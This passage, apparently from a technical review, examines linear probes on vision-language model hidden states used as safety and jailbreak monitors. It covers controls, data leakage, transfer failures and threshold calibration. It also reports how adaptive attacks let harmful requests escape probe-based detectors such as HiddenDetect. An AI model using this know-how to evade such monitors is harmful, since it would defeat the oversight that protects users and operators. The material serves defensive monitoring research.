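| Final prompt token, both inputs | 0.958 | 0.831 | 0.930 | 0.556 |

At the second depth, the final prompt token clearly contains information from both the scene and the request. No rule that uses only one modality could produce 0.958 or 0.930. The pooled AUROCs, 0.980 and 0.954, are also well above 5/6.

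At the last depth, accuracy drops to 0.831 in Qwen3-VL and 0.556 in SmolVLM2. The test set has only about 120 groups, so 0.556 isn't clearly better than a one-modality rule. A developer who read only the last layer of SmolVLM2 might wrongly conclude that the joint label isn't readable at any layer. The drop fits the hypothesis that the last layers prepare the state for predicting the next token, but this experiment doesn't test the cause.

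The control shows that the probe uses both inputs, but not that it recognizes the danger. In Qwen3-VL at the second depth, the probe always ranked the action request above the observation request when the picture was the same, so all its errors must come from ranking the wrong photograph higher. These photographs come from MSSBench chat, where the safe and hazardous images have different sources, so the probe could partly be distinguishing web images from COCO images. Resizing the images would hide the difference in size, but not necessarily a difference in style.

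The requests have a similar weakness. There are only eight observation requests, so a probe might learn to recognize those eight sentences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the probe on new requests.

A stricter version could start from the corrected MSSBench split that Barrios and Barrios released. It contains 88 pairs in which the two images have matching sizes, so the size rule is right exactly half the time. A file classifier trained within that split still gets 0.597, so the files still carry some information about the label.

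### Why adding two scores is enough

The concatenated probe does surprisingly well, given that it combines two runs and the decoder never had the real picture and the real request together in either. On Qwen3-VL at the second depth, it is only 2.8 points behind the probe on the joint state, a difference of three or four test groups. Zhang and colleagues report that the concatenated result lies within the joint probe's confidence interval. On SmolVLM2, the gap is about 7 points.

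The reason is that a linear probe on two concatenated states simply adds two scores:

s = w₁·h_image + w₂·h_text + b

The first term can measure how hazardous the scene is, and the second can measure whether the user wants to act. Suppose a hazardous scene adds 2 and an action request adds 3.

| | Observation request | Action request |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe scene** | 0 | 3 |
| **Hazardous scene** | 2 | 5 |

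The unsafe record ranks first, as it would with any two positive numbers. This ranking requires only that the scenes be compared correctly and the requests be compared correctly, and each comparison can come from a separate run. The high probe accuracy at the final prompt token is therefore not evidence that the decoder computed how the scene and the request relate.

Ranking records within a group is also easier than a monitor's task, which is to apply one threshold to all records. In the example, any threshold between 3 and 5 flags only the unsafe record. But suppose another photograph shows food covered in mold and adds 6 instead of 2. A request to describe this food scores 6, and a request to serve it scores 9. The unsafe record still ranks first in both groups, but the harmless description scores higher than the request to serve the mildly spoiled dish, which scores 5. So no single threshold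 can flag both unsafe records without also flagging that description. A score that increases only when the hazard and the action occur together would avoid this problem. Pooled AUROC partly measures the problem because it compares records from different groups.

When the two probes do equally well, a developer may still prefer the final prompt token to the concatenated probe, because the joint state comes from one ordinary prefill while the two separate states need additional runs. At the last depth, though, the concatenated probe is better in both models, by 2.8 points in Qwen3-VL and about 25 points in SmolVLM2.

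### A label that defeats a sum

Some labels can't be predicted by adding an image score to a text score. Suppose a monitor has to detect questions with a false premise. The photograph shows a red or a green traffic light, and the user asks "Why is it red?" or "Why is it green?" The premise is false when the two colors differ, so the label is an exclusive-or. Let a red light add *a* to the score and a question about red add *b*. The two false-premise cases then score *a* and *b*, and the other two score *a* + *b* and 0. Both pairs have the same total, so no threshold can put both false-premise cases above the other two.

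| Light | Question | Sum of scores | False premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | "Why is it green?" | 0 | no |
| Red | "Why is it green?" | a | yes |
| Green | "Why is it red?" | b | yes |
| Red | "Why is it red?" | a + b | no |

The scores of the two questions with a false premise add up to a + b, as do the scores of the two with a true premise, so no choice of a and b can score both false-premise questions above both true-premise ones. The AUROC within the group is always exactly 0.5. If a is positive, the second row correctly scores higher than the first, but the third wrongly scores lower than the fourth. If a is negative, both comparisons reverse. The same holds for b and the remaining two comparisons.

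A linear probe on the final prompt token can succeed here only if the decoder has already combined the two inputs nonlinearly, for instance by computing whether the colors match, so exclusive-or labels are a much stronger test of a joint readout site. They also arise in practice, such as when a monitor must check whether the damage described in an insurance claim matches the photograph.

The four-way control doesn't include a label like this. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a comparable test for text-only models by crossing two rules with two scenarios. In one example, the first rule lets a bank use simplified checks for inactive retail accounts below $1,000 and inactive institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps the limits. One scenario describes an inactive retail account and the other an inactive institutional account,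 each with $2,500. Simplified checks break the first rule for the retail account and the second rule for the institutional one.

There are 200 such groups. A classifier that uses only word frequencies scored exactly 0.500, whether it received the rule, the scenario or both. The best probe trained on these data, a small neural network on Qwen3-8B's hidden states, reached 0.670. It judged all four cases correctly in 11.0% of groups, compared with 6.25% for random guessing.

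Llama-3.1-8B can solve the task when it reasons step by step, scoring 0.849 on a sample of 40 groups, but it scored only 0.507 when it had to answer with a single token. The hidden states before any reasoning therefore seem to contain little readable information about whether the rule and the scenario conflict. A VLM might do better on the false-premise task, because matching the color of a traffic light is probably easier than finding the right limit and comparing two numbers. But a good result on the spoiled-food type of label is no evidence that it will.

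### Controls for comparing readout sites

A comparison of sites for a joint label needs several controls on the same data:

- an image-only probe, with a fixed placeholder in place of every request;
- a text-only probe, with a gray canvas in place of every picture;
- a linear probe on the concatenated states from those two runs;
- a repeat of the whole procedure with shuffled labels;
- an image-disjoint split for all of these probes.

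The developer has to retrain each of the first three probes on its own inputs, rather than remove the request and give the new state to a probe trained on complete prompts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced or swapped requests in VSCBench and MSSBench without retraining, 6% to 32% of the probe's decisions changed. The labels in these benchmarks don't depend on the request, so the decisions changed because the new prompts had moved the states, and with them the scores.

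After retraining, however, probes with the real request were no better than probes with a placeholder in 12 of 16 comparisons on images outside the training set. In the other four, the real request raised the AUROC by at most 0.017.

The placeholder and the canvas should match the originals in length and size so that they don't introduce new cues. All the probes also need the same search over layers and penalties, because a text-only probe fixed at a poor layer would make the joint site look better than it is.

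**Shuffled labels** show how well the procedure scores when there is nothing to learn. The developer should repeat the entire search over sites and layers, so that this baseline includes the gain from picking the best result. For paired data, the best shuffle swaps labels within pairs, so that each picture or request still has one record of each class. Barrios and Barrios use such swaps as the baseline for their pairwise comparisons.

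As another baseline, Sadhu and colleagues replace the trained probe with 200 random directions and put them through the same search. On their main benchmark, this baseline gave an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.952 for the trained probe. Random directions can score above 0.5 when the two classes differ in many ways, such as length and style. On data like these, an AUROC of 0.7 is poor evidence that a probe has found the intended concept.

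An **image-disjoint split** prevents the probe from reusing a label it memorized for a training photograph. Splitting by case may not be enough if several cases share a photograph. For the four-way control, Zhang and colleagues linked all cases that shared a photograph and assigned each of the resulting 278 clusters to one side of the split.

They also propose a rule for deciding whether using the request helps a probe on a given dataset. The image-only probe must have an AUROC of at most 0.60, and adding the request must raise it by at least 0.10. None of their tests on VSCBench and MSSBench met this standard. But the first condition is too strict for a label like the one in the spoiled-food example, where the best possible image-only rule reaches 0.83 across all four cells. It is better to calculate the AUROC separately among records with the same picture and among records with the same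 request. An image-only probe scores 0.5 in the first comparison and a request-only probe scores 0.5 in the second, so a probe that does well in both must be using both inputs.

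## Robustness to new images, new benchmarks and attacks

A probe can pass every control on its own dataset and still fail in use, because real inputs differ from the training data. Four kinds of change matter here:

- **new images** from the same source as the training images;
- **a new benchmark**, with different pictures and wording, and perhaps a different idea of what is unsafe;
- **a new modality**, when a probe trained on text has to handle requests with images;
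- **attacks**, which are inputs made to get past the model's safeguards, and sometimes past the probe too.

### New images from the same source

Zhang and colleagues split the same benchmarks into training and test sets in two ways. Splitting by request keeps each request text in one set, but the same photograph can appear in both, as happens for 58.5% of the records in MSSBench and 2.0% in VSCBench. Splitting by image keeps each photograph in one set. The table shows results for probes on the average image token, with recall at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms.

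| Benchmark and model | AUROC, split by request | AUROC, split by image | Recall, split by request | Recall, split by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.982 | 0.899 | 88.0% | 29.9% |
| MSSBench, SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.983 | 0.884 | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| VSCBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.883 | 0.890 | 51.6% | 41.3% |
| VSCBench, SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.814 | 0.876 | 34.4% | 34.9% |

On MSSBench, Qwen3-VL's probe lost about two thirds of its recall. The actual false-alarm rate was similar in both tests (2.6% and 2.2%), so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the drop. On VSCBench, where the two splits share few images, AUROC did not fall.

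Each photograph in MSSBench always has the same label, so a probe that recognizes a photograph from training can repeat its label. File size is enough to identify a photograph, since all 578 have different sizes, and a lookup table of file sizes predicted the held-out labels perfectly. The training and held-out sets must have shared photographs, because a lookup table can't predict labels for photographs that aren't in it, although the paper's supplement describes this test as keeping photographs apart. With only 724 training records, a linear probe can memorize photographs too.

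This memorization is visible in the dataset that pairs each photograph with a harmless and a harmful request. Splitting the dataset by request can put one record of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that can use only the photograph then predicts the label from training, which is wrong for the test record. On Qwen3-VL, such probes had an AUROC of 0.11 to 0.29. A score far below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the split before concluding that the readout site is poor.

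Leakage can also change which site looks best. On MSSBench with Qwen3-VL, when the data were split by request, the final prompt token reached 0.970 at its best depth, slightly below the image tokens' 0.982. On unseen images, the final prompt token reached 0.912 and the image tokens 0.899. The final prompt token's lead is too small to trust, especially since 0.912 is the best of four test scores, but the image tokens no longer have an advantage. On SmolVLM2, the image tokens stayed ahead on unseen images, with 0.884 against at most 0.811. Zhang and colleagues report recall on unseen images only for the image tokens.

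### A new benchmark

When a probe moves to a new benchmark, its scores can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a monitor flags everything that scores above 3.

| | Two violations | Two harmless requests | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training benchmark | 5 and 4 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |
| New benchmark, shifted threshold | 9 and 8 | 5 and 4 | 1.00 |
| New benchmark, lost ranking | 9 and 4 | 8 and 5 | 0.50 |

In the second row, every score is 4 points higher, so the monitor flags all four requests. Raising the threshold to 7 fixes this, because the violations still score highest. In the third row, no threshold catches both violations without also flagging both harmless requests. Only retraining the probe can fix this, because its direction no longer separates the classes.

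Both problems appeared when Zhang and colleagues trained image-token probes on one benchmark and applied them to the other. The ranges in the table cover the four depths they tested. The last column gives the recall of a probe trained on the new benchmark itself and tested on unseen images.

| Model and direction | AUROC | False alarms, old threshold | Recall, new threshold | Recall, trained on new benchmark |
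|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench to VSCBench | 0.53–0.67 | 57–79% | 7–15% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSCBench to MSSBench | 0.55–0.61 | 2–6% | 13–17% | 29.9% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, MSSBench to VSCBench | 0.49–0.56 | 55–67% | 3–8% | 34.9% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, VSCBench to MSSBench | 0.48–0.54 | 2–14% | 6–9% | 40.3% |

The threshold set on MSSBench works badly on VSCBench, where it flags 79% of harmless requests. If the scores are normally distributed, this means that harmless VSCBench requests score about 2.5 standard deviations higher than harmless MSSBench requests. Zhang and colleagues set a new threshold from the harmless requests in the new benchmark, which brought the false-alarm rate to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 cases. They measured these rates on the same requests they had used to set the threshold, so the rates would vary more on new data.

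The new threshold did little to improve detection. Even choosing it using the test labels raised average recall by less than one percentage point. This follows from the low AUROC of 0.67. Two normal distributions of equal spread with that AUROC are about 0.62 standard deviations apart, so a threshold with 5% false alarms catches 15% of violations. The measured recall at that depth was also 15%.

The paper compares these results with recall of 34.4% to 88.9% for probes trained on the new benchmark. The upper end comes from the split by request, so shared photographs inflate it. The table's last column is a fairer comparison, and the transferred probes still do much worse.

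It isn't clear why the ranking collapses. MSSBench's safe and unsafe images come from different collections, so a probe may have learned to tell the collections apart, which would help little on VSCBench. This wouldn't explain why transfer from VSCBench to MSSBench also fails, since VSCBench showed no comparable file shortcut. The two benchmarks may also differ in what they count as dangerous.

None of the four layers solved the problem. The deepest had the highest AUROC in both directions on Qwen3-VL but the lowest in both on SmolVLM2. Putting the request before the image hardly helped either, raising the average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.61 on Qwen3-VL and from 0.53 to 0.55 on SmolVLM2.

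The transfer test covers only image tokens in ordinary runs. The nearest evidence for the final prompt token comes from a second run, in which the model was prompted to assess safety. Transferred probes on that token had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.82 on Qwen3-VL, and 0.50 and 0.70 on SmolVLM2. Three of these four are higher than any image-token AUROC on the same benchmark, but recall was only 6% to 31%. Because the prompt changed along with the token position, these results don't show that probes on the final prompt token transfer better than probes on image tokens.

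### When a new threshold is enough

Recalibrating a detector can work well when it still ranks examples correctly on new data. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) presents a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that try to override the application's own). For each request, the detector reads the final prompt token at a range of layers. At each layer, it finds the most similar training examples and calculates what share of them were attacks, then averages these shares to get the score.

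The number of neighbors and the range of layers were chosen on other models, then applied to Gemma-4-E2B. With the old threshold, F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.68 on requests with images and 0.62 on text. Changing only the threshold raised these scores to 0.98 and 0.79. Most of the error on images therefore came from using the old threshold, while some of the error on text had another cause.

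This transfer is easier than the one between MSSBench and VSCBench, because the detector kept only its settings, not a learned direction, and used new reference examples from Gemma-4's own activations. The image test may also be easy, because its harmless pictures come from visual question-answering benchmarks, while many of the attacks are pictures of text.

A threshold chosen to limit false alarms on validation data can produce more of them on test data. Azov and colleagues allowed at most 0.1% false alarms on their validation data, but the version for Phi-3.5-vision had 0.5% on the text portion of the test set, which is still low but five times the limit.

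Reading from the final prompt token gave a higher F1 than mean pooling in three of the four combinations of model and modality tested.

### From text to images

A developer who already has a probe for a text model may want to reuse it in a VLM built on that model. *Internal Activation Revision* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It plots the last token's activations at layers 5, 15 and 31 for two sets of text requests and one set of requests that include images. At all three layers, the two text sets overlapped and the requests with images lay far from both, though distances in t-SNE plots are only a rough guide.

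The researchers then trained a small neural network on each attention head's output to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, using one of the two text sets. On the other text set, about 85% of these networks were still more than 80% accurate, but on the requests with images, nearly all fell to chance. Swapping the two text sets gave similar results. The failure therefore affected heads throughout the decoder, although the study didn't compare the heads with full hidden states or other token positions.

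These accuracies don't show whether the probes stopped ranking requests correctly or only needed a new threshold. If adding an image raised every score by the same large amount, the probe would flag nearly everything and its accuracy on a balanced test set would fall to about 50%, but its AUROC would not change. Reporting AUROC for the requests with images would have distinguished the two cases.

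Half of the image set comes from SafeBench, whose image attacks move the harmful instruction into the picture, so the text no longer contains the words the text probe learned from. The other half comes from VLGuard, apparently from two subsets that the paper describes as containing unsafe queries or unsafe images. If these served as the safe examples, a probe that correctly flagged both halves as unsafe would also score 50%.

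The shift in activations is a good reason to retest a text probe before using it in a VLM, but the fall to chance is weak evidence that the probe's direction has become useless. A useful test would give the model each request as text alone, with a blank image and with a relevant image. If AUROC stays high, a separate threshold for requests with images may be enough. Otherwise, the probe's training data need to include images. Azov and colleagues do both, training on one set of mixed text and image examples and setting a separate threshold for each modality.

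### Attack types absent from training

Attackers change their methods, so a detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on data that contained no attacks.

They first train a linear probe on the final prompt token at every layer, using 100 harmless requests and 100 openly harmful ones. They keep the layers where the probe is at least 90% accurate on validation data. Each request is then represented by a list S of the probes' probabilities, one for each remaining layer.

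The second step uses an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the list and reconstructs it as Ŝ. It trains only on harmless requests, so it should do badly on unusual patterns. The detector's score is the reconstruction error:

δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²

An attack may make a request look less harmful at each layer but still leave an unusual pattern across layers. On average, the probabilities for attacked requests fell between those for harmless and openly harmful requests.

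The next table shows results for six attack types. The first four disguise the request, and the last two use images altered by an optimization procedure. Each cell gives the AUROC, then recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | 0.990 / 48% | 1.000 / 100% | 0.990 / 71% |
| JOOD | 0.967 / 44% | 0.989 / 82% | 0.968 / 77% |
| HADES | 0.999 / 98% | 0.999 / 98% | 0.998 / 100% |
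| MML | 0.965 / 0% | 0.925 / 0% | 0.880 / 0% |
| VAJM | 0.996 / 80% | 1.000 / 100% | 0.994 / 94% |
| UMK | 0.976 / 22% | 0.989 / 79% | 0.992 / 90% |
| Average | 0.982 / 49% | 0.984 / 76% | 0.971 / 72% |

The average AUROC is well above HiddenDetect's 0.77 to 0.83 on these models. But at a strict threshold, the detector missed half the attacks on LLaVA and every MML attack on all three models.

An AUROC of 0.965 and a recall of zero can both be correct. Suppose all MML attacks get almost the same score, and 96.5% of harmless requests score lower. The AUROC is then 0.965. A threshold that allows 1% false alarms is above that score and catches nothing, while one that allows 5% catches every attack. The published results are consistent with this explanation, since a threshold aimed at 10% false alarms caught more than 90% of the MML attacks on LLaVA.

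The detector may respond partly to the form of a request. Its harmless training examples are questions about pictures, and its harmful ones are mostly instructions. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the harmless test request "Write Python code to generate a similar figure" scored higher than an MML attack. They attribute the score to the complexity of the task, but the request is also an instruction. Replacing the harmful training examples with another collection hardly changed the results, but form could still explain them if that collection is also mostly instructions.

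They also tested harmless exam questions in art, computer science and mathematics. On average, these scored close to ordinary harmless requests and well below attacks. This is encouraging, but a set of harmless instructions would be a better test of the format problem.

The detector doesn't depend on a precise choice of layers. Changing the required validation accuracy from 80% to 99% moved the average AUROC by less than 0.015 on each model. Liang and colleagues did not compare the combination with the best single layer or with image tokens. Their layer probes passed 90% accuracy by layer 4, whereas by their account probes on text models usually reach that point around layer 10. The best layer for a text probe may therefore be a poor guide to the best layer for a VLM probe.

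### Unfamiliar and harmful inputs

In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained only on harmless requests often flag other harmless requests simply because they are unfamiliar.

Common tests can hide this. One of their detectors, which measures how far a request lies from harmless examples at layer 16 of LLaVA, reached an AUROC of 0.994, but the harmless requests in training and test came from the same dataset. The same method reached 0.977 on features from FLAVA, a separate model, so the test was easy even without LLaVA's activations.

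Hua and colleagues instead compare distances to harmless and harmful examples:

s = distance to harmless examples − distance to harmful examples

Suppose an unfamiliar request about knitting has a distance of 8 from the nearest harmless examples and 9 from the nearest harmful ones. A detector that only measures the distance from harmless examples flags it as an outlier. The new score subtracts the second distance from the first, giving −1, which correctly places the request closer to the harmless group.

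They chose the layer using nearly identical pairs of harmless and harmful text requests. The middle layers separated the two most clearly and also detected attacks better than other layers. At the chosen layer, the final prompt token outperformed both the average over all tokens and the last five tokens. This is some of the more direct evidence for a particular token position and layer, because the tests include attack types absent from training.

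But including harmful examples doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. When Azov and colleagues tested a version of this method on Phi-3.5-vision, it wrongly flagged 32% of harmless text requests and 9% of harmless requests with images. Both groups were testing a competing approach against their own, so an independent comparison would be useful.

*From "Sure" to "Sorry"* (Gan et al., 2026) combines selected neurons from several layers and reports high detection rates on harmless datasets and attack types absent from training. This is another reason to consider several layers for attack detection, although it doesn't show that neurons work better than hidden states.

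### Attackers who target the probe

Most of these attacks are designed to make the model comply, and any effect on the probe is incidental. A more determined attacker would try to get both a harmful answer and a low probe score.

The available evidence is from text-only models. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested four detectors that read internal signals, each against an attack designed for it, with thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms. HiddenDetect's recall fell to near zero. The share of attempts that both produced harmful output and escaped detection was 78% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

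Jiang and colleagues designed HiddenDetect for VLMs, but this test doesn't measure how it performs on one. There is little reason to expect it to protect a VLM better, since an attacker can alter the image as well as the text. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial inputs may evade HiddenDetect. Liang and colleagues list attacks that manipulate internal representations as an open problem for their own detector.

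The test also can't identify a safer readout site. The detectors use different scoring methods and read different layers, so either could explain a difference in their results. A fair comparison would use the same kind of probe at several sites and depths, and let the attacker adapt to each one. Until someone runs that test on a VLM, a developer shouldn't choose a site on the assumption that it is harder to evade.

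## A procedure for choosing, with its costs

There is no evidence that any site is harder to evade than the others, so a developer has to choose a site based on accuracy, generalization and cost. For example, a hypothetical company runs a chat service on a VLM whose decoder has 36 layers of width 4,096 and receives the image before the request. The company wants to enforce two rules: users may not upload identity documents, and the model may not help with a hazard shown in the image. All its scores are invented.

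### Which inputs decide the label

A human reviewer does the first step without a model. The reviewer judges an image together with a request, then the same image with a different request, and then the original request with a different image.

A photograph of a passport breaks the first rule whether the user asks for a translation or the name of the font, so the document label depends only on the image. The hazard label depends on both the image and the question. If the photograph shows a frayed power cable, asking "How do I run a heater off this?" breaks the second rule, but asking "What is wrong with this cable?" does not. The heater question would be harmless if the cable were intact.

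Small changes in a rule can move it from one group to the other. If the company lets users upload their own passport to have the number blacked out, the document label depends on the request as well. It is better to settle such exceptions from the policy text than to rely on the swaps. Even if the label never changes in 50 swaps of the request, it could still change in as many as 6% of cases (at 95% confidence).

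### Striking out sites and checking the extraction

For the hazard rule, the company eliminates the encoder, the projector and the image tokens as candidates, because none of them can reflect a request that comes after the image. It keeps one of them as an image-only control. The remaining candidates are the final prompt token and the template markers just before it.

For the document rule, every site remains a candidate. The final prompt token is less attractive because the user's wording also affects its state. A passport may fill the frame or lie at the edge of a desk, so the company saves averages over regions of the image as well as the overall average.

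The developer can confirm the token order by swapping the request in two otherwise identical runs, and can log the token's text to confirm that the probe reads the intended part of the chat template. The developer must also check that each saved vector belongs to the right example. Zhang and colleagues do this before any analysis, then repeat the check on a deliberately scrambled copy of each file, which must fail. All 12 files passed, and all 12 scrambled copies failed. They also ran 64 samples alone and with three different choices of batch neighbor, and the image-token states were identical every time.

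### A coarse grid of depths

Next, the company extracts states at four decoder depths: layers 9, 18, 27 and 36. It could save everything, but 1,000 image tokens at 36 layers, with 4,096 values of 2 bytes each, take

1,000 × 36 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 295 MB

per image. Averaging over the image tokens before saving cuts this by a factor of 1,000.

| What the company saves | Per image | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
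| Every image token, all 36 layers | 295 MB | 1.5 TB |
| Average image token, all 36 layers | 295 kB | 1.5 GB |
| Average image token and final prompt token, four layers | 66 kB | 0.33 GB |
| Ten regional averages and final prompt token, four layers | 360 kB | 1.8 GB |

The full states can't be recovered from their averages, so it helps to save them for a small sample. Saving four layers for 200 images takes 6.6 GB and is enough to map where in the picture the signal is. Zhang and colleagues compute the averages in 32 bits, which limits rounding errors in long sums.

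Extraction takes little compute. Kogilathota and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one consumer graphics card to run the prefills for 10,000 questions on eight models and train all their probes, or a little over an hour per model. Labeling usually takes more work. To label hallucinations, the developer has to generate every answer and have a person or program judge it.

For each rule, the company then trains a probe at each remaining site. It also runs the controls, including probes that receive only one of the two inputs, on the same data. Suppose these are the AUROCs on the validation set.

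| Input to the probe (invented results) | Identity documents | Hazard in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, highest regional score | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Average image token, layer 18 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Final prompt token, layer 18 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Final prompt token, gray canvas in place of the image | 0.80 | 0.79 |

For the document rule, the encoder and the final prompt token are too close in accuracy to separate, so the company uses the last row to choose between them. People who upload passports often ask about passports, so the wording is a strong clue to the label. A probe on the final prompt token can learn to rely on the wording and then miss a passport uploaded with the request "make this brighter". The encoder never receives the wording, so the company picks the encoder. For the hazard rule, only the final prompt token clearly beats the probes that lack one input.

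### Refining around the best depth

If layer 18 gave the best result for the hazard rule, the company can extract the final prompt token at every layer from 10 to 26. Each vector takes 8 kB, so storage no longer matters. Where accuracy jumps between two layers in the grid, the company should also test the layers between them, since the rise can be only a layer or two wide. When several neighboring layers do about equally well, the middle one is a safer choice than the highest-scoring one, because the similar results on either side are some evidence that its result isn't luck.

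For the document rule, the same refinement takes place among the encoder's layers, starting around the middle.

### Layer scores that replace a sweep

Some developers choose the layer with a formula instead. *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* presents AutoSteer, a system that triggers a refusal when a probe detects a toxic request. In it, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from pairs of toxic and safe sentences with closely matched wording. For each pair i, they subtract the two hidden states at layer l:

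δᵢ = h_l(toxic) − h_l(safe)

The layer's safety awareness score is the average cosine similarity between the difference vectors of all N(N − 1)/2 combinations of two pairs:

SAS(l) = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} cos(δᵢ, δⱼ)

The score is near 1 when toxicity moves the state in almost the same direction in every pair, and near 0 when each pair has its own direction, which leaves a linear probe little to learn. The subtraction also removes whatever the two sentences share, such as their topic. The score therefore leaves out the variation between topics that a probe has to handle in deployment, where it receives one request at a time.

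Based on this score, Wu and colleagues chose to read layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision and layer 24 in Chameleon, a model that converts images and text into one shared set of tokens. To check the choice, they trained a small neural network at several layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, the network was over 98% accurate at most layers and did best at layer 20. When only the image in a request was toxic, however, it failed at layers 4 and 8 but worked at layers 16 and 20.

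None of the layers tested in Chameleon worked on toxic images with harmless text, although layers 16 and 20 were over 90% accurate when the text was toxic. As a result, the complete AutoSteer system lowered the share of harmful responses on toxic images only from 52.0% to 43.7%, whereas applying the same intervention to every request lowered it to 29.3%. Some layer always scores highest on a formula, even when no layer is good enough. Because the pairs contrast sentences, a high score is better evidence that a layer detects toxic text than that it detects toxic images. The company's document rule would need pairs of images, such as the same desk with and without a passport.

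Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, use a score that needs no examples of harm at all. They look for the layer where an image and its caption have similar representations, on the theory that a classifier trained there will work for both text and images. If aᵢ is the representation of image i and cᵢ that of its caption, the score is

U(l) = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, cᵢ) − 1/(N(N − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} cos(aᵢ, cⱼ)

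We need the second term because all vectors can be similar at some layers. If matching pairs have an average similarity of 0.95 and mismatched pairs 0.90, the score is only 0.05. A layer with similarities of 0.70 and 0.30 scores 0.40 because similarity at that layer depends more on the content.

Verma and colleagues calculated this score on 517 examples with captions written by Molmo-7B, the model they then probed. It was highest at layer 22 of 28. They averaged the states over all prompt tokens and trained a small neural network on the result. Its accuracy at detecting harmful requests that included images was 88.31%. The image test sets they describe consist of attacks, so this figure is closer to recall than to accuracy on a mix of harmful and harmless requests.

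A layer that represents images and their captions similarly may still not separate harmful from harmless requests. For example, it could represent a picture of a frayed cable and the words "a frayed cable" almost identically and still be a poor place to read whether the user plans to plug it in. Averaging over the whole prompt also dilutes the signal from the few tokens that can reflect the request.

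The CARD detector uses many layers to detect unsafe requests and a single layer to categorize them. According to its model card, *CARD Probe Models* (2026), it takes the last token's state at each layer and projects it onto seven fixed directions, one for refusal and six for categories of harm. It combines the projections into one score, which it compares with a threshold set for a target false-alarm rate. Only if the request counts as unsafe does CARD read the selected layer, reduce its state to 256 numbers and pass these to a small network that names the category: crime, hate, misinformation, privacy, sexual content or violence. On data like its training data, the network picks the right category in 88% to 90% of cases. This two-step design makes sense when an operator wants different responses to different violations, since the second classifier only has to handle flagged requests.

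When labels are scarce, a layer score can shorten the list of candidate layers. The company with the hazard rule already has labels for its controls, so it can compare the layers directly and gains little from a score.

### How much the best score overstates

Suppose the company skips the coarse grid and tests all 36 layers at three positions: the average image token, the last image token and the final prompt token. This gives 108 candidates. Assume each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.02, which is typical for an AUROC of 0.85 on a validation set of about 190 violations and 190 harmless requests.

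If all 108 candidates have the same true AUROC and independent errors, the highest of them lies on average 2.5 standard errors above the truth:

2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05

The candidate that scores best on the validation set appears to have an AUROC of 0.90 when its true value is 0.85. With 15 candidates, the expected overestimate is still 0.035, so a coarse grid reduces storage proportionally more than it reduces bias. Quadrupling the validation set halves the overestimate in both cases.

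Correlated errors make the bias smaller. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. The shared part of the error moves all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which candidate scores highest.

| Correlation between errors | Expected excess, 108 candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | 0.023 |
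| 0.95 | 0.011 |

A separate test set removes the bias. The winning probe's validation score is its true AUROC plus an error, and the company picked the probe partly because that error was large. The error on new examples had no influence on the choice, so it averages zero. In the example, the winner scores 0.90 in validation and 0.85, give or take 0.02, on the test set.

This works only if the company tests one probe. If it takes ten finalists to the test set and reports the best, the reported score is again inflated by up to 0.03. The same happens more slowly when a team changes the layer after a disappointing test result and tests again. After the first such change, the test set has become validation data, and the team needs a new test set.

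Zhang and colleagues divide each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. They choose the depth by its AUROC on the training data, so they don't use the other two parts for this choice. But a probe with more weights than training examples can score very well on its training data at almost any depth, so a separate validation part is usually worth holding out. Zhang and colleagues assign each image to a part by a hash, a number computed from the file's contents. An image therefore stays in the same part when the dataset grows, but a resized copy gets a different hash and can end up in a different part.

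### The final test and the threshold

The company tests each chosen probe once, on images not used in training or selection and on data from a second source. For the document rule, the second source might be phone photographs from other countries if the training images were scans. For the hazard rule, both the pictures and the requests should come from new people, because a probe can learn the phrasing of a few annotators.

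If a probe does well on the first set but badly on the second, the company needs more varied training data and then a fresh test.

The company sets the threshold only after this, using harmless requests from its own traffic that it has used for nothing else. This step needs no violations, but it does need enough harmless examples. Zhang and colleagues had between 264 and 343 in each calibration set. With 300 examples and a target of 5%, the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points around the target, so rates between 2.5% and 7.5% are to be expected. To get within 0.2 percentage points of a 1% target, the company would need about 2,500 harmless requests.

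Raw traffic is easier to collect than reviewed traffic, but it contains some violations. If 1% of requests are violations and all of them score high, a threshold that flags the top 5% produces about 4% false alarms, which is tolerable. A threshold that flags the top 1% flags almost only the highest-scoring violations and misses any weaker ones. For strict thresholds, someone has to review the highest-scoring calibration examples and remove the violations.

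### When the score arrives and what it costs

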